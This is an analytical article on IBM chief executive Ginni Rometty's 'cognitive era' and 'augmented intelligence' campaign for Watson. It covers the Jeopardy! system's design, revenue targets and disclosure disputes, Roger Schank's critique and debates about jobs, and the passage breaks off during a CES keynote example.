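# Ginni Rometty's "cognitive era" campaign for IBM Watson

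## How Watson became the centre of IBM's strategy

Watson began as a question-answering computer system that IBM built to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where it beat two human champions in February 2011. IBM later put the name on a family of artificial intelligence services. Ginni Rometty, the company's chief executive from 2012 to 2020, made Watson the centre of her strategy. She told clients, investors and the public that Watson opened a "cognitive era" of computing. She preferred the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because she expected the technology to assist people rather than replace them.

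Rometty joined IBM as a systems engineer in the early 1980s. She became chief executive on 1 January 2012 and chairman that October, according to The Economic Club of Washington, which hosted her in 2014. She was the first woman to run the company. IBM had about 431,000 employees and yearly revenue of roughly $100 billion.

That revenue was shrinking. Lev-Ram (2014), in *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty gets past the Big Blues*, counted nine quarters of decline in a row by September 2014, so the slide began in the spring of 2012, a few months into Rometty's tenure. Business customers who had once bought IBM machines and hired consultants to set them up had begun to rent software and computing power over the internet, known as cloud computing. In 2013 Amazon beat IBM to a contract to build a private cloud for the CIA, even though IBM protested that its bid was $54 million lower. The trend began before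 Rometty's tenure, according to MIT Technology Review's *Don’t Blame Watson for IBM’s Slide*. Her predecessor, Samuel Palmisano, had hidden it by selling unprofitable divisions, buying high-margin software companies and returning billions of dollars to shareholders. He had also promised investors earnings of $20 a share by 2015, which put pressure on Rometty while she tried to build something new.

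Watson was the most famous thing IBM's laboratories had produced in years. In one of her first acts as chief executive, Rometty gave a webcast to the company's 3,000 researchers. One of them told Lev-Ram that she opened it by announcing a new era of "cognitive computing".

### How the *Jeopardy!* system answered a question

On *Jeopardy!* the host reads a clue phrased as a statement, and the first contestant to buzz in may name the person or thing it describes. A right answer adds the clue's value to the contestant's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so a good player has to find an answer in about three seconds and also judge how likely it is to be right. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes DeepQA, the design IBM's researchers used to do both.

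Before any game, the team loaded the system with encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, and software expanded this library with related passages from the web. During play the system had no web access. It first analysed the wording of each clue. In one of the team's examples, a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, the software parsed the sentence, picked out any word that gave the type of answer wanted (here only the pronoun "he") and marked the part of the sentence that the answer should replace. It could also split a complicated clue into simpler ones. The researchers could not simply write a table of answers for each type, because a sample of 20,000 clues contained 2,500 explicit answer types, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the sample. Looking an answer up directly in a database worked for fewer than 2 percent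 of clues.

The system then gathered candidate answers. Several search engines searched the library, and the software pulled names, titles and other answer-sized snippets from the results, several hundred of them for a typical clue. For 85 percent of clues, the right answer was in the top 250. For the rest, the system had almost no chance, since no later step could add an answer that the search had missed. A quick, computationally light test of whether each candidate was the right kind of thing then cut the list to roughly 100.

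The system then searched again for each remaining candidate, adding it to the terms of the clue, to collect passages that might support it. More than 50 scoring programs graded this evidence. For the pardon clue, one retrieved passage stated that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. Programs that counted shared words or measured matching strings of text gave "Ford" and "Nixon" nearly the same score. Only a program that compared the logical structure of the clue and the passage gave Nixon a higher score, as the person who received the pardon. Other programs checked dates and places. When a clue asked who took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes, and the date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. When a clue asked which country shares Chile's longest land border, plain search gave Bolivia the higher score because a border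 dispute had put it in the news, while the geographical evidence supported Argentina.

To decide how much each score should count, the team ran the system over training clues with known answers and fitted a statistical model to the results, with different weights for different kinds of question. The system merged duplicate answers, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and the model then ranked the candidates and estimated the probability that the top one was correct.

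Watson used that probability to determine when to buzz. For a clue worth *v* dollars and a confidence of *p*, the expected change in score from answering is *pv* − (1 − *p*)*v*, or (2*p* − 1)*v*, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. Watson also took the state of the game into account, and it stayed silent when its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduced the number of clues it answered but increased the share it got right. By 2010 the system could attempt 70 percent of clues and get about 85 percent of those right. An older IBM question-answering system, after four weeks of adaptation, had got 13 percent of all clues right. Early versions of Watson needed two hours per question on one processor, and the team cut this to three to five seconds by spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores.

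IBM used 90 servers with 2,880 cores for the televised match, according to Communications of the ACM. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter.

The design showed promise outside the quiz. Ferrucci and colleagues tested it on a different set of questions from a government-backed research competition, and accuracy rose from 51 percent to 67 percent after they adapted the system. To adapt it, they added components made for the new questions and retrained the model on examples with known answers. A business customer would likewise need a body of documents, experts to supply correct answers, and engineers to fit the two together, and much of the commercial difficulty that followed involved these requirements.

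### The Watson Group and the $10 billion target

On 9 January 2014 Rometty announced a separate business unit, the Watson Group, with an investment of more than $1 billion over several years and about 2,000 staff. "We don't create new units very often," she said at the launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM invests $1 billion in revolutionary Watson cognitive computing engine* (2014). The investment included $100 million for start-ups that would build products on Watson. IBM put Michael Rhodin, a senior vice president from its software business, in charge of the group and gave it a headquarters at 51 Astor Place in Manhattan. It also assigned a third of its research division to the next version of Watson.

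The unit reported directly to Rometty, and the number of people working on Watson rose four- or fivefold, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facing Doubters, IBM Expands Plans for Watson* (2014). She met the unit's leaders every month, which was unusually close attention from a chief executive for a product with so few sales.

*IBM Struggles to Turn Watson Computer Into Big Business* (Wall Street Journal, 2014) reported that Watson's total revenue was under $100 million as of October 2013. The newspaper had obtained the transcript of an internal conference call from that month. On the call, the executive in charge of Watson set out a plan to reach $1 billion in annual revenue by 2018. Rometty then told the executives that she hoped for $10 billion a year within ten years.

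The Journal reported the target as $10 billion in annual revenue within ten years, and IT Business Edge's *Is IBM Watson Struggling?* (2014) repeated it correctly the same day. Several other outlets misreported it. BGR (2014) described it as $10 billion in total sales over the ten years, a far smaller goal, and SiliconANGLE's *IBM struggling to monetize Watson* (2014) gave the right amount but moved the deadline up to 2018. Even if the 2018 plan succeeded, sales would then have had to grow by about 58 percent a year for five years to reach the target, which equaled a tenth of IBM's 2013 revenue.

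IBM's spokesman told the Journal in response that the company was making "excellent progress" with clients and partners. A columnist at Silicon UK thought the criticism somewhat unfair, since IBM had always said Watson was in its early phases. That is a reasonable defence of the $100 million, but a weaker one of the $10 billion, because Rometty chose that figure herself after seeing the early results.

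In her letter to shareholders that spring, Rometty discussed the new unit alongside poor results for 2013. IBM's revenue had fallen 5 percent to $99.8 billion, and she conceded that performance "did not meet our expectations". She named the hardware business as one of two problems. She also described Watson as the system that had launched the next era in computing.

### From one system to a family of businesses

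Over the next two years IBM changed what it sold under the Watson name. The *Jeopardy!* system only answered questions, and it ran on a roomful of dedicated machines. The Watson Group split its abilities into separate online services, of which question answering was one. Outside programmers could call these services from their own software through application programming interfaces (APIs). eWeek counted 13 of them in test form at one early stage. According to *A Letter from the Chairman* (Rometty, 2016), there were more than 30 by the end of 2015, and 80,000 developers were using them.

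IBM then created new units, each aimed at a type of customer. Watson Health was the first to cover a whole industry. In September 2015 it opened a site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that initially had room for about 700 people. IBM expanded the unit by buying Explorys, which held data on 50 million people; Phytel, which made health-management software; and Merge Healthcare, a medical imaging company that cost $1 billion (Fortune, 2015). The unit's cancer projects became its best-known work.

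In October 2015 Rometty announced a consulting arm, Cognitive Business Solutions, backed by another $1 billion. IBM staffed it with more than 2,000 consultants to help clients use the technology (IBM, 2015). Darrow (2015) read the move as a sign that IBM was still looking for ways to make money from Watson. This reading has some merit, since a consulting force of this size would have been hard to justify if customers could have set up the services unaided. But IBM had also long sold advice alongside technology. A further unit, Watson Internet of Things, dealt with data from sensors in cars, buildings and wearable devices. IBM built it around The Weather Company, whose forecasting platform already handled 26 billion inquiries a day in the United States.

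In her letter to shareholders for 2015, Rometty wrote that IBM was no longer a "hardware, software, services" company and was "emerging as a cognitive solutions and cloud platform company". She presented the two businesses as interdependent, with Watson extracting value from data and IBM's cloud delivering the results. In June 2016 she told an audience that cognitive computing was the biggest bet IBM would make in its 105-year history (Fortune, 2016). By then IBM's revenue had fallen for 16 quarters in a row.

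In a January 2016 article on IBM's decline, MIT Technology Review agreed with the Financial Times that the company had put so many technologies under the Watson brand that it was hard to tell what Watson was.

### Why outsiders could not measure the bet

Investors had to estimate Watson's sales from much larger totals. IBM grouped its growth businesses under the label "strategic imperatives", which by 2015 meant analytics, cloud, mobile, social and security. These businesses brought in $29 billion that year, or 35 percent of revenue, up from 22 percent two years earlier. Rometty's letter gives growth rates for all five but no revenue figure for Watson.

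The 35 percent share partly reflects a drop in IBM's total revenue, from $99.8 billion in 2013 to $81.7 billion in 2015. Revenue fell partly because IBM had sold businesses with little or no profit. The same $29 billion would have been 29 percent of IBM's 2013 revenue. The categories also overlapped, mainly where IBM delivered a product through the cloud, so a Watson service could plausibly count as both analytics and cloud.

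Before IBM's investor briefing in February 2015, Rometty promised more openness, telling reporters that management would offer "uncharacteristic detail", as Clancy (2015) reported in *Here’s what Ginni Rometty will tell IBM investors*. A year later, IBM reorganised its financial reporting and created a segment called cognitive solutions. At the investor day on 25 February 2016, an analyst asked why, if transparency was the aim, IBM did not report Watson separately. Rometty replied that IBM was "building an era, a platform, an industry", according to Darrow (2016) in *IBM Vows Transparency on Financial Reporting, With One Big Exception*. She said some competitors did not disclose such figures for a decade, so she would protect and nurture the business, and "we will disclose eventually".

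She had a point about competitors, since Amazon had begun publishing sales for its cloud unit only the year before. An early sales figure for Watson, compared with a ten-year goal, would also have invited the kind of headline the Journal wrote in 2014. But her argument would have been stronger for a side project. IBM had named Watson as its future and was asking shareholders to judge the company by it without giving them the sales figure they needed.

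Analysts had to estimate Watson's revenue. Toni Sacconaghi of Bernstein Research put it at less than $200 million for 2015, which would be under a quarter of one percent of IBM's sales. Katy Huberty of Morgan Stanley thought the best available indicator was a software line within the new cognitive segment, and its revenue had been flat. David Kenny, who had come from The Weather Company to run Watson, told Fortune that it already made money but gave no details. None of this is conclusive, because Sacconaghi was estimating from outside IBM, Huberty's indicator mixed Watson with other software, and Kenny had good reason to be upbeat.

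At the same investor day, Rometty put the opportunity in cognitive computing at $2 trillion over the next decade. An analyst objected that IBM had once forecast a huge market in running other companies' business processes, and that it had fallen short. Asked where the $2 trillion would come from, Rometty said it was mostly new: "It's not stealing from anything, but creating new value." Her research chief, John Kelly, said instead that most of it would come from cutting waste in supply chains, research and other operations. Darrow (2016), in *Through Machine Learning, IBM Braintrust Sees Better Days Ahead*, also asked how much of such a market would go to IBM and how much to Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which neither answer addressed.

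The complaints continued, and McIntyre (2017), in *Where Is Watson?*, collected a year's worth of them. One came from the investment bank Jefferies, which protested that IBM had not supplied enough past figures to compare its new software categories over time. Meanwhile, the broad category of strategic imperatives kept growing. In January 2017 Rometty announced that it had passed 40 percent of revenue and, in the same sentence, that IBM was the industry's leading "cognitive solutions and cloud platform company", according to AIwire's *IBM Reports 2016 Fourth Quarter and Full Year Financial Results* (2017). The percentage could easily be taken as the share of revenue from cognitive and cloud products. Gerard Baker, the Wall Street Journal's editor in chief, had already taken it that way when he interviewed her in October 2016, putting "cognitive computing and cloud computing" at about 40 percent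 of IBM's revenue. Rometty does not correct him in the edited transcript published in Outlook Business' *IBM's Big Bet on Cognitive Intelligence*.

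## What Rometty meant by the cognitive era

"Cognitive computing" was IBM's name for systems that understand, reason and learn instead of following a program. John Kelly, IBM's research chief, gave a fuller definition in *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, an article for the Computing Research Association. He wrote that earlier systems were deterministic and cognitive ones are probabilistic. For example, a payroll program given the same timesheets always prints the same pay slips, while a cognitive system offers hypotheses and recommendations that are more or less likely to be right.

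The "cognitive era" was Rometty's name for the period these systems would begin in both business and technology. She expected it to last for decades. "Cognitive Business", IBM's slogan from October 2015, described the kind of company that would do well in it. In *Transformation in the Era of Cognitive Business* (Rometty, 2016), a speech at Tsinghua University in Beijing, she summarized the idea as digital business plus digital intelligence.

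Rometty used "digital" to describe a company that already ran on cloud services, data analysis and mobile devices. She called this a foundation and not a destination. "Digital is the wires," she told Fortune's editor in an interview (Lorenzetti, 2015, *Ginni Rometty*). On this view, a digital company collects and moves data, while a cognitive one can also interpret it.

Rometty's distinction between "cognitive" and "artificial intelligence" was harder to defend. She argued that AI was only part of a cognitive system, which must also work in natural language and know a field such as medicine or metallurgy. But language and specialist knowledge had both been part of AI research for decades. She was also inconsistent, and in the Fortune interview she treated "digital intelligence" and AI as two names for one thing. She came closest to a real distinction at Tsinghua, where she conceded that it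 was hard to say these systems were not artificial intelligence but argued that they had a very different purpose, to augment human intelligence. This distinguished the systems by their use, not by how they worked. Kelly had another reason to avoid the older term, which he thought Hollywood had co-opted.

### Three eras of computing

IBM described the cognitive era as the third era of computing. In the first, the tabulating era, machines such as Herman Hollerith's punched-card equipment counted things. In the programmable era that followed, machines carried out instructions that people had written, and in the cognitive era they would learn.

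Rometty was already telling this history in October 2012, when an interviewer at a Fortune conference asked her what she meant by "cognitive". She replied that there would be too much data, and too much uncertainty in it, for anyone to program machines with everything they should know. In Huey's *Transcript* (2012), she also estimates that the eras last "20, 30, 50 years each", so she was not promising quick results then.

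Others at IBM took up the story over the next 16 months. Kelly told a Johannesburg audience in February 2013 that he expected a move from programmed to cognitive computing within a few years, as Wilson (2013) reported. He then wrote a book on the subject, *Smart Machines*, with the IBM writer Steve Hamm. Wladawsky-Berger (2013) summarised an early extract, in which the tabulating era starts in the nineteenth century with Hollerith and Charles Babbage. At the launch of the Watson Group in January 2014, Michael Rhodin started it instead with IBM's own founding in 1911, according to Taft (2014), in *IBM Launches $1B Watson Business Unit*. A month later the group's slides, IBM's *A New Era of Computing* (2014), put the three starting dates at 1900, 1950 and 2011. And in the annual report for 2013, IBM's *What will we make of this moment?*, Rometty wrote that IBM had "launched this era" by winning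 *Jeopardy!*

Rhodin's turning points all come from IBM's own history: its founding, its mainframes and Watson. None of his eras begins with the personal computer, the internet or the smartphone, from which other companies took most of the profit. This is defensible if we sort computers by how they get their instructions, since all of those machines ran programs and so belong to the programmable era. But by that test, 2011 is an odd place to begin the next era. In the 1950s, the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that improved with practice, and email filters had been learning to recognise spam from examples for years before Watson played. Showing a system of this kind to a large public, as the *Jeopardy!* match did, is less significant than starting an era.

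### The argument of the CES keynote

Rometty put the whole case together on 6 January 2016 at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. Her subject was the "Internet of Things", the sensors and connected devices on display around her, and executives from Under Armour, Medtronic and SoftBank joined her on stage to show what they were doing with Watson. Taken from the transcript in The Singju Post's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty’s CES 2016 Conference Keynote* (2016) and set in order, her argument runs as follows:

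1. About 80 percent of the world's data is unstructured, and ordinary software can store it but not interpret it.
2. Systems like Watson can interpret it, because they understand, reason and learn instead of following a program.
3. Once every company is digital, the advantage will lie with those that understand their data.
4. A new era of business and technology is therefore beginning, and IBM supplies its platform.

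### Where the 80 percent came from

Rometty gave no source for the 80 percent figure at CES or in her letter to shareholders two years earlier. The figure was already old by then. John Mancini, a past president of AIIM, an association for the content management industry, once tried to trace it. In *Deconstructing a Content Management Urban Legend* (Mancini), he writes that the closest he came to an origin was an attribution to a 1998 report by the accountants Coopers & Lybrand. His association had no copy of the report, and nobody claimed the free membership he offered for one. Years later he asked 500 senior executives to guess what share of their own organisations' information was unstructured, and their answers averaged 63 percent.

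Specialists had disagreed about the figure well before Rometty used it. Grimes (2005), in *Structure, Models and Meaning*, found it plausible but disliked the word "unstructured". An email has plenty of structure, but perhaps nobody has built a model of it that a database can use. TDWI's *Unstructured Data* (2007) called the figure a myth and attributed it to companies selling search and data-integration software.

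The number has turned out to be about right as a share of storage. Stouse, in *The Data Refinery Problem*, cites an estimate from the market research firm IDC that 78 percent of all stored data is unstructured. But storage is a poor measure of what a business can learn from its data. A minute of video can take up as much space as several hundred thousand payment records, and for most banks the payment records matter more. Rometty also moved between different totals, sometimes speaking of the world's data and sometimes of information. She counted sensor readings as unstructured, although a temperature with a time attached fits easily into a table. "Dark" data, which a company does not use or in some cases does not know it has, is a separate category, and much of it could be structured. Stouse also cites a survey of more than 1,300 business and technology managers that put 55 percent of company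 data in this category.

Before Watson, computers could already use some of the unstructured data said to be "invisible" to them. Search engines had indexed text for two decades. Davenport and Kirby, in *Just How Smart Are Smart Machines?* (2016), point out that factories had long used machine vision to find parts and read bar codes. Still, companies held a great deal of text, sound and video that their software made little use of, so a weaker form of the premise holds.

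### What "understand" and "reason" could mean

Rometty gave her clearest definition of reasoning in October 2015, at a symposium run by the research firm Gartner. She explained that when these systems are asked a question, they take in all the information they have, "stack up a set of hypotheses", test them against the data and decide which one deserves the most confidence. They can also show the ranking and the evidence behind it. *Machines will learn just like a child, says IBM CEO* (TechCentral.ie, 2015) reported the exchange. Her description accurately summarizes how the *Jeopardy!* system worked. At Tsinghua a year later, she went further, telling students that the systems understand, reason and learn "like your brain does".

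Watson's most famous mistake is a good test of that comparison. For the last clue of the first game in the 2011 match, in the category "U.S. Cities", contestants had to name the city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a Second World War battle. The correct answer was Chicago, with O'Hare and Midway, but Watson answered "Toronto", followed by five question marks.

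A person who knows that Toronto is in Canada would rule it out before thinking about airports, but Watson had no rule for doing so. David Ferrucci, who led the project, explained afterwards that the system had learned from past games to give category titles little weight, since the right answer often fits the title only loosely. The words "U.S. city" would have counted for more if they had been in the clue. There are towns called Toronto in the United States, and the Canadian Toronto has a baseball team in the American League, so the texts in Watson's library contained some evidence that Toronto was an American place. The system also found little to connect either city's airports with the war. It gave Toronto a confidence of 14 percent and Chicago 11 percent.

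Watson's ranking worked as designed but produced an absurd answer, because each piece of evidence only raised or lowered a candidate's score and no single fact could rule a candidate out. If "understand" means knowing what a category called "U.S. Cities" excludes, Watson did not understand the clue. Yet its 14 percent confidence in the answer was sensible. At that level it would not have answered an ordinary clue, but the final round requires every contestant to write a response. Confidence estimates are useful in a business system because staff can check the doubtful answers themselves. The example supports a narrower claim than Rometty's, that Watson could rank possible answers and estimate how far to trust the best one.

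The phrase "not programmed" is also an overstatement. IBM's engineers wrote most of the *Jeopardy!* system, and it learned mainly how to weigh the evidence. Rometty wrote in her letter for 2015 that cognitive systems "never stop learning". In practice, Watson learned when people gave it new documents and correct answers.

Some of her listeners at the Gartner event had doubts. Daryl Plummer, the Gartner analyst interviewing her, asked whether they were simply talking about artificial intelligence. Rometty replied that these were sensing systems whose behaviour had "some great similarities to how you and I learn", giving the example of Watson looking at a skin lesion and considering whether it was melanoma. Her example hardly answers Plummer, since recognising images is a standard AI problem. David Liska, who ran IT services at the institute that operates the Hubble telescope, agreed that people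 needed help with data that was "moving faster than we can keep up", but he did not accept that the machines would reason. He thought they were only as smart as the people who worked on them and would stay that way without "another cognitive leap".

At CES, Rometty described cognitive as the "ability to think, to learn, to understand". Rhodin, another IBM executive, was more careful, telling Davenport and Kirby that Watson "doesn't have the ability to think on its own".

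### Bob Dylan and "outthink"

IBM took the idea to a mass audience in the same week as the Gartner event, with a television commercial in which Bob Dylan chats with Watson about music and love. Watson says it can read 800 million pages a second and that Dylan's themes are that "time passes" and "love fades". Vanian (2015), in *Bob Dylan gets tangled up in Big Blue*, noted how odd it was for Dylan to sell data services for IBM when so many of his songs attack government, war and occasionally a corporation.

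Ann Rubin, the IBM vice president in charge of the campaign, told the trade magazine Adweek that it was a point of view IBM would use throughout its marketing, sales work and messages to staff, not just in advertising. She summed it up in the word "outthink", saying that with cognitive computing a customer could "outthink cancer, outthink risk, outthink doubt, outthink competitors".

In an awards entry published by Cannes Lions (2016), the agency, Ogilvy & Mather, said it fed Watson the lyrics of more than 300 Dylan songs, and the analysis suggested that his persona had grown more rebellious with age. It also had Watson analyze Stephen King's autobiographical writing and Serena Williams's match statistics. The entry credits the campaign with almost 30 million YouTube views and with lifting IBM from sixth place to first among preferred IT companies. It also lists a rise in IBM's share price,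 but gives no evidence that the commercials caused it. Even if one discounts an agency's account of its own work, the campaign clearly reached people.

### Roger Schank's objection

By 2015, Roger Schank had worked on getting computers to understand language for almost 50 years. He had founded a company called Cognitive Systems in 1981 and published a book called *The Cognitive Computer* in 1984. On 19 November 2015, he called Watson "a fraud" in *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI*, a post on his blog, Education Outrage.

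Schank argued that people use words to get at the ideas underneath, whereas a program like Watson counts words and finds which ones tend to occur together. He thought this might be useful, but he did not consider it understanding. He cited the Dylan commercial as proof. Anyone who remembered the 1960s, he argued, would describe Dylan as a protest singer who belonged to the anti-war movement, and nobody would name "love fades" as his main theme. Counting words misses the protest because the songs do not state it. "The Times They Are a-Changin'" mentions neither Vietnam nor civil rights, and listeners hear the protest in it because of what they already know about the period. Schank compared Watson to someone in his twenties he had recently met, who had never heard of Dylan and knew little about the 1960s.

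In his second example from ordinary life, someone mentions that a friend has been buying a lot of sleeping pills. A person hearing this thinks of suicide at once and suggests going to see the friend. That response comes from knowing about people and their troubles, not from the words alone.

Schank argued separately that reasoning requires goals, plans for reaching them, some grasp of what other people believe, and past experience to draw on, and that a point of view also helps. He asked what Watson's view of ISIS was, and remarked that a dog has no view of ISIS either but at least knows how to get his attention. Finally, he warned from his own career that inflated promises about an earlier technology, expert systems, had brought on the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when funding dried up and serious work on language stopped. He expected IBM's claims to bring on another.

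"Counts words" is unfair to the *Jeopardy!* system, which also analysed grammar, but it better describes what the public saw in the commercial. The agency had given Watson lyrics and no history, so it could not find out what the songs meant to the people who first heard them. Schank was right about that case, but later events contradicted his view that the gap in background knowledge was a limit of the whole approach. Language models trained on far more text can place Dylan in the protest movement and recognise the worry in the remark about sleeping pills, and the AI winter Schank predicted did not come.

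Schank and IBM disagreed less about goals than the tone suggests. Kelly listed "self-directed goals, common sense, and ethical values" as uniquely human qualities that people would bring to the partnership. He and Schank therefore largely agreed on what Watson lacked, but disagreed about whether a system without those qualities could be said to reason. IBM was free to use "reason" in a technical sense, but it ran into trouble by using the word in commercials, where viewers would take "reason" and "outthink" in their ordinary sense. Schank could fairly have called this misleading, but he did not establish the intention to deceive that "fraud" implies.

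### Whether understanding data gives an advantage

The business half of Rometty's argument rests on a question she asked the Gartner audience: "when everyone's digital, what differentiates you?" (OHanlon, 2015, *Gartner Symposium/ITxpo 2015*). It is a good question, because a tool that every competitor owns gives none of them an edge. At CES she answered that companies able to understand their data "will be at an advantage", as reported in CRN's *IBM's Rometty Betting Big On Watson's Ability To Power 'Cognitive Era'* (2016).

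But the same reasoning applies to her answer, because IBM offered Watson's services to anyone who would pay, including its clients' rivals. In *Digital Today, Cognitive Tomorrow*, her 2016 essay in MIT Sloan Management Review, Rometty cited an IDC forecast that more than half of the teams developing apps would build in cognitive services by 2018, up from 1 percent in 2015. If that was right, being cognitive would soon set a company apart no more than being digital did. A company would need an advantage that rivals could not rent, most plausibly data that only it held. Rometty did stress data at CES, but much of what she offered there, such as weather records and social media posts, was also for sale to everyone.

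Some companies did not need Watson's capability. David Lloyd, who ran a firm that made virtual customer-service agents, told Taft in 2014 that for the average retail bank Watson was "like buying a Formula One car for your 20-minute commute". Most of his clients' customers wanted one right answer to a simple question. Lloyd had a commercial reason to think so because he was selling an alternative, but the cost of training Watson made his point worth taking seriously.

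### A forecast about computing and a forecast about IBM

With the slogan, Rometty predicted both that systems that learn from data would become a general layer of computing, present in most software much as databases already were, and that Watson would be that layer. She wrote in her essay that it was becoming possible to build "a kind of thinking" into virtually every digital product. According to AIwire (2015), she told the Gartner audience that Watson was a "silver thread" running through all of IBM and would come to run through their companies too. Her letter for 2015 defines cognitive as something broader than AI and, in the next sentence, calls Watson "its embodiment."

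The CES premises could all be true and the new layer could still come from Google, Microsoft, a company that did not yet exist, or free software. Concluding that it would come from IBM requires at least two more premises. First, the methods behind Watson would have to be the ones that carried over to other tasks. This was far from certain, because engineers had built Watson around a quiz show and had to adapt it for each new subject. Davenport and Kirby noted in 2016 that Watson could answer detailed questions about text but did not handle structured numerical data or make predictions, though IBM was adding abilities quickly. Second, customers would have to prefer IBM's version to the alternatives, which a lead in 2011 did not guarantee.

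IBM's own past should have suggested caution. The company helped make the personal computer a standard office machine in the 1980s, but Microsoft and Intel earned most of the money. Rometty's letter for 2013 lists PCs among the lower-margin businesses that IBM had left. Her three-era history omits this episode, in which a correct forecast about computing did not make the corresponding forecast about IBM correct.

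The distinction mattered more to IBM's shareholders than to its clients. A client who believed the general forecast could start with Watson and switch if a better supplier appeared, but shareholders gained only if clients stayed.

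## Augmented intelligence: assisting people, not replacing them

Companies that bought Watson would give it work their employees did, and Rometty faced questions about jobs as soon as the Cognitive Business campaign began. At the Gartner symposium in October 2015, Daryl Plummer asked her about machines replacing people. She answered that Watson would help call-centre staff do a better job and help doctors sort through possible treatments. TechCentral.ie reported that the aim was "augmenting what man does".

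In her letter to shareholders for 2015, Rometty called worries about jobs "legitimate questions". She replied that cognitive technology "does not replace, but rather enhances, human capabilities", and called this "intelligence augmentation". She repeated the idea to students at Tsinghua in October 2016, and later that month gave Gerard Baker an example from pop music. Watson had analyzed five years of tweets and other text to gauge the public mood, and the lyrics of hit songs to find what made them popular. The producer Alex Da Kid had then used the results to make a record. In the interview published by Outlook Business, she summed up the idea as "augmented intelligence. Not artificial intelligence."

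Rometty qualified the claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2017. *These Are IBM's 3 Tips for Using AI in Business* (Zillman, 2017) reports her saying that automation might replace some professions entirely, but that at most of IBM's business partners "it will not be man or machine". In a later Davos interview, reported in Fox Business' *Artificial intelligence will propel the world forward*, she said she wished the technology "wasn't called artificial intelligence". By April 2018 she was telling students at Stanford that AI should stand for "augmented intelligence" (Schoenberger, 2018).

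### Licklider and Engelbart

Rometty also spoke at Davos of a "very symbiotic relationship" between people and machines, according to Entrepreneur. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had used the same image in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to take over that work, while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), by Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, was broader. It treated a person's tools, language, methods and training as one system, and looked for ways to improve it so that people could work through harder problems.

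Rometty gave the machine more of the thinking than Licklider and Engelbart had. Licklider left hypotheses to people, whereas Rometty described Watson as forming and ranking its own. Engelbart's user would work through a problem at the screen, while a doctor using Watson would receive a list of answers. Licklider suspected that the partnership between people and machines might be temporary, because machines could eventually outdo the brain at most of its work, but Rometty presented it as lasting. Licklider and Engelbart imagined people choosing to use a computer for their own work, but IBM sold Watson to employers, who decide which tools their staff use and how many staff to keep.

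### The doctor with too much to read

Rometty's favourite example was a doctor choosing a treatment. According to Kuo's *An Insight, An Idea with Ginni Rometty*, which reports her Davos interview with the CNN host Fareed Zakaria, medical data was doubling every 60 days and researchers were publishing 8,000 papers a day. No doctor could keep up. At Tsinghua, Rometty said Watson would read a patient's record, which might run to hundreds of pages, look at the X-rays, suggest further tests and rank the possible diagnoses and treatments by priority.

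Rometty expected doctors to want more than an answer from Watson. "People don't want a black box," she told Zakaria, so Watson would also show its confidence level and sources. Doctors or patients could exclude some kinds of treatment in advance. On this argument, Watson enhances the doctor's work because the doctor still makes the final choice, with better information.

This is a reasonable way to design a medical system, but if doctors cannot keep up with the research, it is not obvious how they would know when the list is wrong. Checking the evidence for three treatments does take much less reading than finding them among thousands of papers, and a doctor may also know things about the patient that the record leaves out. But checking still takes time and skill, and it does not help much with a treatment that the search missed.

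The skill may also fade with disuse. In a general workplace survey by IBM (2026), 71 percent of human resources chiefs named the ability to supervise, validate and override AI output as the workforce's most essential skill. Only 29 percent of employees ranked judgement as important, and 60 percent worried that AI was eroding their skills. A doctor who accepts the system's top option almost every time still formally has the final say, but the system's ranking determines most of the decisions.

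### Design, tasks and employment

"Assisting people, not replacing them" can be a claim about design (the system advises and a person decides), about tasks (the person works faster or better with the system than without it) or about employment (employers will go on needing roughly as many people). The example of the doctor supports the claim about design and, if the advice is good, the claim about tasks, but it gives no evidence about employment.

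Suppose 100 call-centre workers each answer 40 calls a day, and a program that only suggests replies lets each answer 50. The centre could then handle the same 4,000 calls with 80 people. Keeping all 100 busy would take 5,000 calls a day, so demand would have to grow by 25 percent, the same as output per worker. A person still makes every decision, but that doesn't affect whether the extra calls arrive.

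Rometty predicted at a Bloomberg conference in New York in September 2017 that "complete job replacement" would affect "a very small percentage" of jobs, while 100 percent of jobs would change (BenefitsPRO, 2017). She blamed "fear-mongering" for the gloomier predictions.

She was right to separate jobs from the activities within them. Zillman (2017), in *At Davos, IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Downplays Fears of a Robot Takeover*, cites a 2013 Oxford study that estimated 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk from automation and a 2016 OECD paper that put the figure at 9 percent. The OECD's estimate was lower largely because it allowed for the mix of tasks in each job, some of which machines could not do. But "complete replacement" is a narrow measure of harm. In the call centre above, 20 people are out of work even though the machine has not completely taken over any job, since the remaining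 80 people all still answer calls. Rometty's forecast is also hard to test because she gave no number or date.

She proposed training as the remedy for the changes. At Davos she promoted "new collar" jobs, such as cloud computing technician, that people could qualify for without a traditional degree, according to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Designed to Augment Human Ability and Opportunity* (2017). She acted on this at IBM, where 15 percent of hires had no four-year degree by the time she stepped down in 2020, she later told Goldman Sachs in an interview.

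### A trainer and a shop assistant at CES

Two of Rometty's guests at her CES keynote in January 2016 described Watson doing work that people are paid to do. One was Kevin Plank, chief executive of the sportswear company Under Armour, who showed a fitness app that compared each user with similar people among the 160 million on the company's platform. His own group was 4.6 million men aged about 40 to 45, who weighed 192.4 pounds and slept for 6 hours and 38 minutes on average. He said Watson would coach users in future. If someone who always ran on Thursdays had slept for only five hours, it might suggest yoga instead. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, he said this need not be "a personal trainer that costs $80 an hour", because a Watson system could do it.

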